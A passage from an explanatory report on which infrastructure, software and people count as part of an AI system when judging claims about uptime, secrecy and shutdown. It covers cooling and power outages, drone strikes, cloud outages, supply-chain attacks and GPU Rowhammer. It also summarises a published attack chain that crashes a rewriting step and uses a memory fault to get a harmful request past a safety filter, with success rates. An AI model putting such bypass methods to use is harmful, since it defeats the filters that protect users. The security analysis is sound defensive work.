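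The accident also complicates the earlier advice to rely on generators as an independent safeguard as long as someone tests them regularly. Google did test them, and the test led to the repair that left the site exposed. A test with both breakers closed could pass every quarter without revealing the flaw. Google has since changed the logic to check the breakers' positions as well as the voltage, and the site's staff now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift. Google also gave itself until 15 November to check sites with similar layouts and PLCs from the same makers, which is sensible because several buildings could have the same flaw.

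Three months earlier, a cooling failure had interrupted Google services in the Netherlands, in a building that another company operates. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) traces it to a 3-millisecond voltage drop on 15 July. Breakers tripped on both utility feeds. The backup supply for side B took over, but the one for side A failed because of faulty electrical components. Two of the three affected rows of servers switched to side B. The third tripped an overload breaker and lost all power.

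A chiller controller caused greater trouble when it dropped offline during those 3 milliseconds and failed to signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had electricity, but they shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had put the redundant cooling source out of use. About two hours after the voltage drop, the hall reached 44°C. Staff got the water moving by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control, and the cooling recovered fully 4 hours 41 minutes after the fault.

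The interruption lasted 14 hours 55 minutes, though no single service was down for that long. Bare Metal Solution, which rents out whole servers, had the longest outage at 12 hours 57 minutes. VMware Engine, which hosts private clouds, was down for 9 hours 24 minutes, and the storage service NetApp Volumes for 8 hours 31 minutes. The first outage affected 9 customers and the second 20, so this was a small incident by Google's standards, and none of the three is specifically an AI service. But the same chain of events would threaten an AI hall too, and a densely packed one would have had far less than two hours.

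The hypothetical chiller controller in the previous section has a real counterpart in the Netherlands, where the interim repair included a portable UPS for the chiller controllers.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has disclosed much less about its cooling failure in northern Virginia. According to its status posts, reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026), the problems began at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time on 7 May 2026. Temperatures rose in a single data centre, and servers shut down to protect the hardware. Customers lost virtual machines and storage volumes, and the failure disrupted other AWS services, including SageMaker, its service for building and running AI models. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had trouble for about seven hours.

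Couchbase's *Performance Degradation in AWS US-EAST-1 (AZ use1-az4)* (2026) indicates that AWS had marked the incident as resolved about 30 hours after it began, although a small number of machines and volumes were still impaired. At the time of the outage, The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* noted that Amazon hadn't explained why the cooling fell behind. A stopped pump, a bad controller setting and a hot day would each add a different entry to a list of components, so a customer can learn from this outage that cooling matters, but not which part to ask about.

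Backups had also failed together before these cases. In July 2022, during extreme heat, a Google site in London suffered the "simultaneous failure of multiple, redundant cooling systems", according to a company report quoted in ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*. In March 2025, a power cut in Ohio set off a cascading failure in the uninterruptible power supply system and degraded Google services for 6 hours 10 minutes, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* (2025).

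Specialist AI clouds have the same problem. On 20 November 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, switched off some of its computing capacity to reduce heat while the company that runs the building tried to restore cooling. *Cooling issue in US-EAST-15A* (outages.live, 2026) lists CoreWeave's service for running AI models among those affected. A separate power incident at the same location had affected that service between 22 October and 3 November.

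### What a shared cooling plant does to an uptime claim

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a missing component can matter. Suppose a developer runs its model on two groups of servers, either of which can handle all the traffic. Each group is available 99.9% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or one millionth, which is about 32 seconds a year.

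Now suppose that both server groups depend on one cooling plant, which is available 99.95% of the time. The service is down whenever the plant is down, and also when the plant works but both groups have failed. If c is the fraction of time the plant is down and u is the fraction of time each server group is down, the service is down for a fraction c + (1 − c) × u² of the time. The plant accounts for 0.05% of 8,760 hours, or 4.38 hours, so expected downtime is about 4.4 hours a year, roughly 500 times the 32 seconds from the servers alone.

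| Arrangement | Expected downtime a year |
|---|---|
| Two server groups at 99.9%, cooling ignored | 32 seconds |
| Same servers, one shared cooling plant at 99.95% | 4.4 hours |
| Better servers at 99.99%, same shared plant | 4.4 hours |
| Original servers, two independent plants at 99.95%, either one sufficient | 39 seconds |
| Same, but a tenth of each plant's downtime is shared with the other | 27 minutes |

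Making the servers ten times more reliable barely changes the result, because they weren't causing the downtime. A second cooling plant helps a great deal if the two plants fail independently. If only a tenth of each plant's downtime comes from causes that stop both, such as identical controller software, the expected downtime rises from 39 seconds to 27 minutes. The developer would gain more from finding that shared cause than from buying a third plant with the same controller.

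Assuming 99.95% availability for the cooling plant isn't especially pessimistic. At that rate, the plant would take about 17 months to accumulate as much downtime as the London outage, which had a different cause but the same effect on customers. The calculation leaves out the time machines need to restart, which was a large part of the London outage. It also gives a long-run average, whereas a real plant might run for five years without trouble and then fail for a day.

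### When one customer's heat reaches another

Customers who share a cooling plant can also affect each other when everything is working. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models six racks that draw on one coolant distribution unit. Each rack's temperature depends on the heat from its jobs, the heat it loses to the room, and the heat the coolant carries away. The coolant removes more heat when its flow increases or when the temperature difference between rack and coolant is larger. The pumps' total flow is limited, so sending more coolant to one rack can leave less for the others.

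In the model's equation, once temperatures have settled and ignoring the small heat loss to the room, the temperature gap between rack and coolant is proportional to heat divided by flow. A rack that sits 20 degrees above its 27°C coolant is at 47°C. If busier neighbours leave it with 20% less flow and its own work doesn't change, the gap grows to 25 degrees and the rack warms to 52°C.

The equation in this calculation is the same whether the racks belong to one company or six. It doesn't show how often customers in working data centres disturb each other, or whether one could do so on purpose. Whether they do depends largely on spare cooling capacity. Supermicro offers a 250-kilowatt coolant unit for its rack of up to 135 kilowatts, which leaves at least 115 kilowatts spare. Two such racks at full power would need 270 kilowatts of cooling, more than the unit can provide.

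Electrical capacity can run short in a similar way. In the Dutch outage, the third row of servers lost power when its load moved to side B and tripped the overload breaker. Google attributes this to a discrepancy in how the load was deployed. A backup path may be adequate for the equipment in the original plan but not for what people have installed since. For an uptime claim, the other loads on a shared pump or breaker therefore count as part of the system, even if the developer has no right to know whose they are.

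### Drone strikes on data centres

Data centres can be damaged by attacks as well as accidents. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit AWS data centres in the Gulf. According to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*, AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a site in the United Arab Emirates and caused sparks and fire. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two facilities there and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it.

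The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026) quotes an AWS statement that reports structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, "additional water damage" from "fire suppression activities". Fire protection usually goes on the list because it keeps the building safe, but under the test it also counts because its normal operation can destroy the servers.

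The lost or degraded services included EC2 (Amazon's virtual servers), S3 (its main storage service) and DynamoDB (a database), according to Aviatrix (2026). The operator in the earlier example keeps copies of its model in S3. If those copies were in the same region as the machines that run the model, an outage like this could make both unavailable.

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage". Services were still disrupted ten days later, on 11 March, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Haranas reports that drone activity disrupted the region's sites again some weeks later, and that customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centres.

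Multiplying probabilities, as in the calculation with the two server groups, doesn't work for deliberate attacks. Two buildings with separate cables, pumps and generators may be independent with respect to equipment faults, but an attacker who wants both down will target both. Distance and national borders then matter more than duplicate feeders. In February 2026, a developer with servers in two buildings in the Emirates could have made an honest claim about equipment failure, but it would not have helped anyone judge the risk of an attack in March.

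Customers can also be harmed by an attack aimed at another customer of the same cloud provider, a risk that a drawing of the cooling loops would not show. *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain facility because of US military workloads. If that was the reason, other customers suffered because they shared a provider with the US military.

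### Reaching the controllers from the internet

Google's two outages in 2026, neither of which involved an intruder, show what an intruder could do by taking over the right controller, such as stopping the pumps or withholding the generators' start signal. Haranas attributes the year's major cloud incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and less to cyberattacks. The evidence on remote attacks against power and cooling is mostly studies of what attackers might be able to reach, and the two most relevant studies come from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

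In June 2026, Claroty, which sells security for industrial and building equipment, announced flaws in network cards for Vertiv's backup power supplies and in Trane's Tracer SC+ cooling controller (SecurityWeek, *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers*). Security Boulevard's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Disrupt Data Centers* (2026) reports that the cooling flaws could let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in, and that Claroty worked with both makers on patches. The research is useful despite Claroty's commercial interest, because an operator can check directly whether it owns these models and has installed the patches.

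Claroty's *State of CPS Security* draws on data about more than 750,000 devices inside large data centres. Of the 174,577 infrastructure devices, a category that covers power, cooling and building management, 993 were directly exposed to the internet, where an outsider could reach them (0.57%, although Claroty prints 0.4%). One of the 3,695 cooling devices was exposed.

Claroty puts more weight on devices "one hop away", which are adjacent to a system with risky connections to the internet. These make up 18% of the infrastructure devices, including 33% of the cooling devices and 41% of the power distribution units. An attacker would still have to break into the neighbouring system and then reach the device from there. The 18% is therefore an estimate of how many devices deserve a closer look, not of how many an outsider could switch off.

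*An Invisible Attack Surface*, by TrendAI, another security company, reports 6,300 industrial and building control devices within 1 kilometre of 1,063 US data centres. TrendAI found them using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The devices look genuine, since TrendAI discarded most of the 73,847 raw records as unreliable, and many of the devices reveal their maker, software version or even the name of the room they serve.

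However, according to TrendAI's breakdown, only 100 of the 1,063 data centres had any exposed device nearby. The 6,300 entries also share 3,991 internet addresses, so there may be fewer than 6,300 separate machines.

The devices may not be near the data centres, because TrendAI took their locations from the places where internet providers register their blocks of addresses, which are often city centres. As a result, 92% of the devices are mapped to just 15 points. A controller that appears to be next to a data centre could be across town, and even one that is next door may run the heating in an office block. TrendAI acknowledges that it can't tie devices to buildings. A neighbour's heating controller matters to the data centre only if something connects the two, so TrendAI is wrong to argue that this limitation strengthens its finding on the grounds that an attacker might exploit neighbouring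 systems too.

The same problem weakens TrendAI's comparison by age. TrendAI found exposed devices near 13.1% of data centres permitted since 2021 and near 4.9% of those from before 2010, and suggests that builders in a hurry may be neglecting security. But because so many devices are assigned to so few points, the difference could also reflect how close newer data centres happen to be to those points. The study's best evidence comes from only sixteen devices, which are Vertiv or Liebert products designed for data centres and server rooms and so probably cool or power computers somewhere.

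In April 2026 the Russian hacktivist group Killnet claimed access to 120,000 backup power devices across 6,000 networks, according to a threat-intelligence company that Claroty cites. The attack would be serious if true, but the number comes from the attackers, who have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

None of these surveys can replace an inspection of the building when a claim is about a particular AI system. The operator can trace which networks each controller is on, including any separate internet line a contractor installed for maintenance, and check who can log in. A secrecy claim may require checking more controllers than expected, because BACnet, the protocol TrendAI found most often, also carries commands for door access and fire systems. The operator should also compare the main and backup units, since Claroty warns that hardware backups may have the same weaknesses as the equipment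 they replace.

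## Counting networks, cloud software and management hardware

The control plane and a server's management controller can each take a model offline, expose its weights or alter its answers, though neither appears on a floor plan. A failed pump can also take a model offline, but it rarely exposes the weights or alters an answer.

### What a control plane can do to a running model

Developers usually package a model's serving software as a container image, a file that contains a program and the libraries it needs. A container is a running copy of that image. It has its own files, but it shares the core of the operating system with the other containers on the machine. The control plane, often a program called Kubernetes, chooses a server for each container, starts it, and supplies the passwords and keys it needs, called secrets.

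Anyone who takes over the control plane gets four powers over the model:

| Power | Possible misuse | Claim that becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Place a job | Put the model on the same machine as an attacker's job | "The model runs only on machines we don't share" |
| Replace the image | Start an altered version that copies every conversation to an outsider | "Users' conversations stay private" |
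| Read secrets | Take the key that decrypts the stored weights | "Nobody outside the company can copy the weights" |
| Stop or restart a job | Restart the model after an operator has stopped it | "An operator can switch the model off" |

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, point out that someone who tampers with the scheduler can also delay or skip a step in a chain of programs. If that step is the filter for dangerous content, users get unchecked answers even though nobody has altered the model or the filter.

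The control plane therefore belongs inside the boundary for almost every security claim. The exceptions are narrow. A digital signature can show that a stored file of weights is the one the developer released, no matter who runs the servers, as long as somebody checks it on a separate machine. Confidential computing runs a job in a hardware-protected area of a processor. It aims to keep the control plane from reading the weights, but physical attacks on the protected memory can undermine it, and the control plane can still stop the job even when the protection works.

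All of this can happen without an attacker. A wrong network setting can connect a test environment to the internet, and the best-documented failures of cloud software are accidents.

### A missing address and the servers that couldn't start

Programs find each other by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates those names into the numeric addresses of machines that can respond. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how that translation failed for the database service DynamoDB in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025.

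AWS updates these address records automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the lists. Each copy runs in a different group of data centres so that one can fail without stopping the others. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's record, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor, which was starting a routine clean-up, then deleted the old list as out of date. DynamoDB's name now had no addresses. The automation couldn't repair the record, so staff had to repair it themselves.

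The Enactors failed by interfering with each other, which would not have happened with a single Enactor. The generator controllers in London, by contrast, shared the same faulty logic.

The address record was restored after 2 hours 37 minutes, at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until 1:50 p.m. The AWS program that manages the physical machines holds a lease on each one, and the regular checks that keep the lease active depend on DynamoDB. During the outage, the leases gradually expired. A machine without a lease can't take new virtual servers, so customers saw "insufficient capacity" errors even though the machines still worked. When the database returned, the program had so many leases to restore that they timed out before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming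 requests and restarted parts of the program, and by 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again. A backlog in another program then left many new servers without a working network connection until 10:36 a.m.

Virtual servers that were already running kept working. A model loaded before midnight could probably have kept answering requests if it didn't itself depend on DynamoDB. But its developer could not have counted on being able to add machines for the morning's users or replace one that crashed. AWS's container services had trouble launching containers for about fourteen and a half hours.

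A running service can't run indefinitely without the control plane, either. Redshift, a data-analysis service, replaces its servers when their login credentials expire without renewal. When new servers couldn't start, some customers' clusters got stuck halfway through the replacement, and AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. Anyone who claims that a model can keep running without its control plane should say for how long. The lifetime of its shortest-lived credential is a reasonable first guess.

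### Locked out of the account

An identity service checks who or what is logging in and decides what they may do. It falls inside the system's boundary for any claim about secrecy, because anyone who can issue valid credentials can open the storage that holds the weights. The AWS outage showed a less obvious dependence on a distant region.

For about an hour and a half, many customers could not sign in to AWS's management console. People using a root credential, the master login for an account, got errors even outside Virginia. Redshift customers in every region could not use one kind of login, because a defect made Redshift rely on the identity service in Virginia regardless of where it was running. A developer that kept its servers, data and staff in Germany could therefore still have had Virginia on its list.

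Customers also couldn't open a support case for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and its designers had built it to bypass the account-information system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, which caused the site to block legitimate users.

AWS reports no case of someone getting in who should have been kept out. An identity service that locks everyone out when it fails protects secrecy, but it also locks out the person who needs to stop a misbehaving model. The claim "an operator can switch the model off" therefore requires a tested emergency login that works without the usual identity service.

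Accounts as detailed as this one are not a fair sample of cloud failures, because AWS promises a public summary only after an event with broad impact, such as the failure of a significant percentage of requests to a control plane. Readers can learn from these summaries how large failures spread, but not how often a single customer loses access for an afternoon.

### Healthy servers that nobody could reach

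A program needs a route for its data as well as an address. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses, known as prefixes, they can deliver to. If no network announces a prefix, machines with addresses in it are unreachable from the internet, even if they are running normally.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, makes these announcements for customers who bring their own addresses. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how a new clean-up task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes Cloudflare was announcing for such customers. The task should have queried a database for only the prefixes awaiting deletion. Because it left a value in the query blank, the database returned every customer's prefixes, and the task started deleting them. An engineer stopped it after 50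 minutes. Tuber and Trumic say the whole incident lasted 6 hours 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours 7 minutes.

The faulty code was part of a programme meant to make changes to Cloudflare's network safer by replacing risky manual steps with automatic ones. Engineers had tested what happens when a customer removes a prefix, but not when a task removes one without a customer's request.

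One affected customer was Laravel (2026), which hosts web applications. Its servers and databases kept working, but for about 3 hours 15 minutes users could not reach its control panel or some of the applications. Laravel had backups for most of its infrastructure but no backup way to announce its IP addresses. A developer can easily leave the same gap in an AI service by duplicating every server but still depending on one company's table of address prefixes.

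Withdrawing a route cuts people off without exposing anything, but announcing one too widely can pull traffic onto networks that were never supposed to carry it. A month earlier, according to Cloudflare's *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (2026), a faulty policy had announced prefixes from its internal network to all its neighbours in Miami. Encryption should keep the contents of such traffic private, but that privacy then depends on whoever holds the keys.

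### When rerouting spreads the failure

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 began in the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its office software. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) summarises the company's preliminary report. An update in July had introduced a bug that could make a gateway server freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's load tests missed the bug because they used only older, weaker hardware, which was less prone to freezing. The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

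About 15 hours before the main outage, a problem with Teams, the chat and meeting service, caused its traffic to move from one gateway system to another. Microsoft calls the two systems "independent", but the second also carried email, and the Teams traffic added to its load. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. Servers began to freeze, and the traffic management system sent their users to the servers that still worked.

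This made things worse because the remaining servers had to carry more load. If the total load stays the same and a fraction f of the servers is down, each remaining server carries 1 ÷ (1 − f) times its normal load. That is 1.16 times with 14% down, twice with half down, and five times with 80% down. Microsoft lost more than 80% of the gateway servers in under two hours. Restarting them didn't help at first because waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed each server that came back, according to a Microsoft executive's post quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026).

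Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into separate units in different regions, but another fault let the failure spread between them. Haranas reports that the outage lasted more than 24 hours and lists Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot among the affected services. OpenAI and Anthropic were also affected, though the outage probably disrupted their email and meetings rather than their models.

For an uptime claim, the system's components include the servers, the rules for rerouting traffic, and any other service that could switch over to the same gateway. A developer can check for these dependencies by asking what happens to the last working server when all the others have failed, and whether the gateway rejects excess requests or accepts them until it freezes.

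### Where the software comes from

The package mirror in the earlier example held copies of outside libraries. Smith and Ingram describe a real attack on a package source in late 2022. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, kept a library called torchtriton in its own package index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python. The installation program checked both indexes but gave priority to PyPI, so people who tried to install a test version of PyTorch got the attacker's package. The malicious package collected usernames, files from the user's home directory, and environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys.

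The attacker exploited the rule about which index to prefer and did not have to break into PyTorch's index. That rule could be a single line in a configuration file. For a secrecy claim, the list needs to include a mirror's settings for where to look, and in what order, as well as the mirror itself.

Weight files can also carry programs. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and more were turning up in early 2025. These used a file format that can run code while a program loads the file. Weights downloaded from a stranger therefore need the same checks as software.

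A container image needs them as well. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious image could take full control of the machine that ran it and so reach the data and models of other customers on the same hardware. Wiz sells protection against such problems, but Nvidia confirmed this one. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Nvidia's advisory, which warns of possible data tampering and information disclosure.

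MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an assessment from 18 July 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists no known exploitation but rates the potential technical impact as "total". Nvidia has fixed the flaw, although Wiz had disclosed a similar one in the same toolkit the year before. Wiz also warns that a server can be at risk without being exposed to the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image. A boundary drawn around internet-facing machines would leave out both such a server and the source of its images.

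### The second computer on the server board

Staff can use a server's management controller from another room or country, even when the main operating system has crashed. The controller has its own software, its own login and usually its own network connection. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) explains that the controller's software runs outside the main operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources. Security software on the main operating system may therefore not detect someone using the controller.

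In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller software that let attackers bypass the login remotely. Censys lists its severity as 10 out of 10. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first flaw in a management controller that CISA added to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* dates the listing to 25 June, gives 16 July as the deadline for dealing with the flaw, and includes an instruction to stop using the product if no fix is available.

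The listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw in a real attack, but it doesn't establish how many servers the attacker reached or whether any of those servers ran AI. According to an Ars Technica report, which Peter (2025) reposted to a mailing list, CISA gave no further details, and an attacker who controls one management controller can use it to reach the others. This risk matters most in a large cluster, where hundreds of servers may have identical controllers on one network.

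Management controllers belong inside the system boundary for claims about secrecy, uptime and shutdown, since a controller that can restart a server can undo an operator's decision to turn it off. They are easy to miss because a customer who rents a virtual server usually can't see the controller, and the server's owner may think of it as part of the building's maintenance equipment. An inventory needs at least the controller's software version, the network it is on, and everyone who has its password.

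### Sharing a machine with strangers

Co-tenancy means several customers' jobs run on the same physical machine. Cloud providers do this because hardware is expensive and few customers keep it busy all day. They can divide a GPU by space, giving each customer a fixed part of the memory, or by time. With time-slicing, the GPU runs one customer's job for perhaps a quarter of a second, then another's, and both customers' data can stay in memory throughout.

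Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in cells arranged in rows. Accessing one row very rapidly can make charge leak from the rows next to it, flipping a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to touch. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade when Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, became the first to produce it on a separate GPU card.

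Researchers tested an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out and that uses GDDR6 memory. They searched four of its memory banks, spending about 30 hours on each, and found eight bits they could flip. They then ran five image-recognition models on the card and arranged the data so that one of the weights was stored in memory that included a vulnerable bit. Flipping one bit reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.02%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%.

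One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. The models used 16-bit numbers, in which five exponent bits set the number's scale. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and far outweighs everything else in the calculation. Flipping a less important bit does almost nothing. Of the four flips the researchers tried on the models, two destroyed accuracy and two barely changed it.

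The headline result is the best of 50 attempts for each model, although on average eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the accuracy. Conditions also favoured the attack, because the attacker's job shared the GPU by time-slicing, the software that allocates memory reused freed space predictably, and error correction was off. The same method flipped no bits on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory.

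Error correction (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. The kind on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two, but it may miss three or make the error worse. Lin and colleagues recommended ECC in 2025 as an effective defence, though it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. Nvidia also recommends it.

That advice is no longer sufficient for some cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested Nvidia's A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 with a method that concentrates more accesses on the rows that matter. With error correction off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. On the A6000, this was about 7,000 times the rate in the first experiment. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, where error correction can't repair them.

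With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, each of which forces a GPU reset. Lin and colleagues assume, based on earlier work on cloud machines, that a reset takes 0.3 hours, which would put the card out of use for 0.3 of every 1.32 hours, or 22.7% of the time. They also used the errors to gain full control of the host computer, after about four days of preparation and with the attacker as the machine's only user. Three earlier attacks from the past year had achieved similar control, but only with error correction off.

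The experiments still leave out most of the hardware behind the largest models. The 2026 method caused no bit flips on the tested cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100, or on newer cards with GDDR6. None of these papers reports a Rowhammer attack on a commercial AI service. A developer that rents whole machines with these data-centre chips can reasonably give low priority to memory faults caused by other customers, but one that shares an A6000 by the hour should not.

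For a claim such as "the answers come from the weights we released", the other jobs on the machine are inside the boundary unless something isolates them from the model. Checking the stored weights file would not reveal the fault, which changes only the copy in memory. One remedy is to keep different customers' data in separate memory banks, as Nvidia's method of dividing a GPU by space does. Renting the whole GPU also works, because no other customer's jobs run on it, but it costs more.

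### Combining a software flaw with a memory fault

A memory fault is more useful to an attacker when combined with an ordinary software bug. Banerjee and colleagues studied a chat service with three parts: a program that rewrites each question more clearly, a filter model that blocks harmful requests, and the model that answers. The rewriting program hinders attackers because attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer often depend on exact wording.

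The attack has three steps. First, a known type of software flaw crashes the rewriting program, so the service passes questions on without rewriting them. Then a memory fault changes the filter's copy of the question so that the filter classifies it as harmless, while the answering model receives the original. Finally, added text gets the answering model to comply. In tests on 50 harmful requests, the most effective kind of memory change got past the filter 94% of the time, and the added text worked on the answering model for about 82% of requests.

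The paper calculates an overall success rate of 75% for this version by multiplying three probabilities (0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82), rather than by counting complete attacks that succeeded. The first is the chance of causing the memory fault, which the researchers took from earlier work on a different Rowhammer attack. The calculation assumes that the three probabilities are independent and that crashing the rewriting program always works. The answering model in their tests was also very small by current standards.

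The assumed attacker knows how the service is built and can run jobs on the same physical hardware, but has no administrator rights or physical access. Much of the difficulty is getting onto the right machine, which would be much harder if the control plane chose machines unpredictably or never put different customers on the same one.

The attack's design is more convincing than its success rate. The service's engineers had made the rewriting program optional so that a crash wouldn't interrupt users, which is sensible for uptime. The program would fall outside the system under the product test, since the service works without it. But it is part of the system for a claim about harmful answers, and perhaps the service should stop a request when the program fails.

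### Who was supposed to turn on error correction?

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The provider looks after the building, the hardware, and the software that separates one customer from another, while the customer looks after what it puts there, including its data, accounts and settings. How much the customer has to do depends on the product. A customer who rents a bare server has to maintain the operating system, while one who sends questions to a finished model over the internet manages little more than passwords and data.

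GPU error correction doesn't fit neatly on either side of this line, because it is both a feature of the provider's hardware and a setting. Lin and colleagues note that AWS and Google let customers' virtual machines switch it off, and that systems with GDDR memory leave it off by default because it reduces speed and takes up space. The memory can end up unprotected if the customer assumes that the provider protects its own memory chips, while the provider assumes that a customer who can change the setting has chosen the one it wants.

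Cloud customers cannot always turn on error correction. For their 2026 experiments, the researchers rented three of the four cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. A customer renting those cards could not have fulfilled a contract that made them responsible for memory protection.

Monitoring has the same problem. The GPU counts the memory errors it corrects, and a sudden rise can signal an attack. An ordinary user's program can read the counter, so the provider may leave monitoring to the customer, while the customer may consider failing memory the provider's responsibility. The counter also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so someone has to check it before then.

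Cloudflare's outage included a disagreement of this kind. At 19:19, Cloudflare told customers that they could restore their own prefixes through its website. Laravel tried at about 19:40 and found the option unavailable, because its prefixes were locked and only Cloudflare could unlock them. Cloudflare acknowledged the problem at 20:50, over an hour later.

A written list of duties helps only if both sides check that they can carry them out. The developer can have its serving software check at start-up that error correction is on for each GPU, and not load the weights if it is off. This takes a few lines of code and doesn't depend on what either company assumed. For components the developer can't see, such as the management controller, it has to ask the provider which software version is installed and who can log in, and record the answer as an assumption with an owner and an expiry date.

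## Counting operators, contractors and remote staff

Under the test tied to the claim, a person is part of the system if something they do, or fail to do, could make the claim false. They might make a mistake, take a bribe, have their password stolen, or be too busy to respond when a machine needs human input. If a developer asks a cloud provider for a list of everyone who can log in to a management controller, the list will probably include people the developer has never met.

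Whether a claim about the system holds depends on what operators, contractors and remote staff can access, not on their job titles or who pays them. FedRAMP's wording already includes personnel, but it helps to separate four kinds of access because each could make different claims false.

| Role | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system waits for this person's decision | A remote worker who tells a stopped robotaxi whether to go | Nobody answers, or the answer is wrong |
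| This person can change the system | An engineer who edits the system prompt | One unreviewed edit alters every answer |
| This person can touch the equipment | A technician, a cleaner or a firefighter | Somebody plugs in a device or moves a machine |
| This person carries data in and out | An employee who pastes a report into a chatbot | Confidential text leaves with no break-in |

One person can have several of these roles. An administrator who maintains the serving software may also paste parts of it into an outside chatbot to find a bug.

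### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

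According to Waymo's (2026) filing to its California regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

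Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these were at dark traffic lights, since the regulator's definition can also include a car stuck in ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Its summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

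A modest rise in requests can cause a long delay. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 36 requests a minute. If requests rise by 39%, to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person. In practice the backlog would grow more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't make new requests, but its passengers would still be stuck in the junction.

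Those figures are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at a time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which may be more than enough or far too few, depending on how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven self-driving companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff step in.

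### When the hotline was busy too

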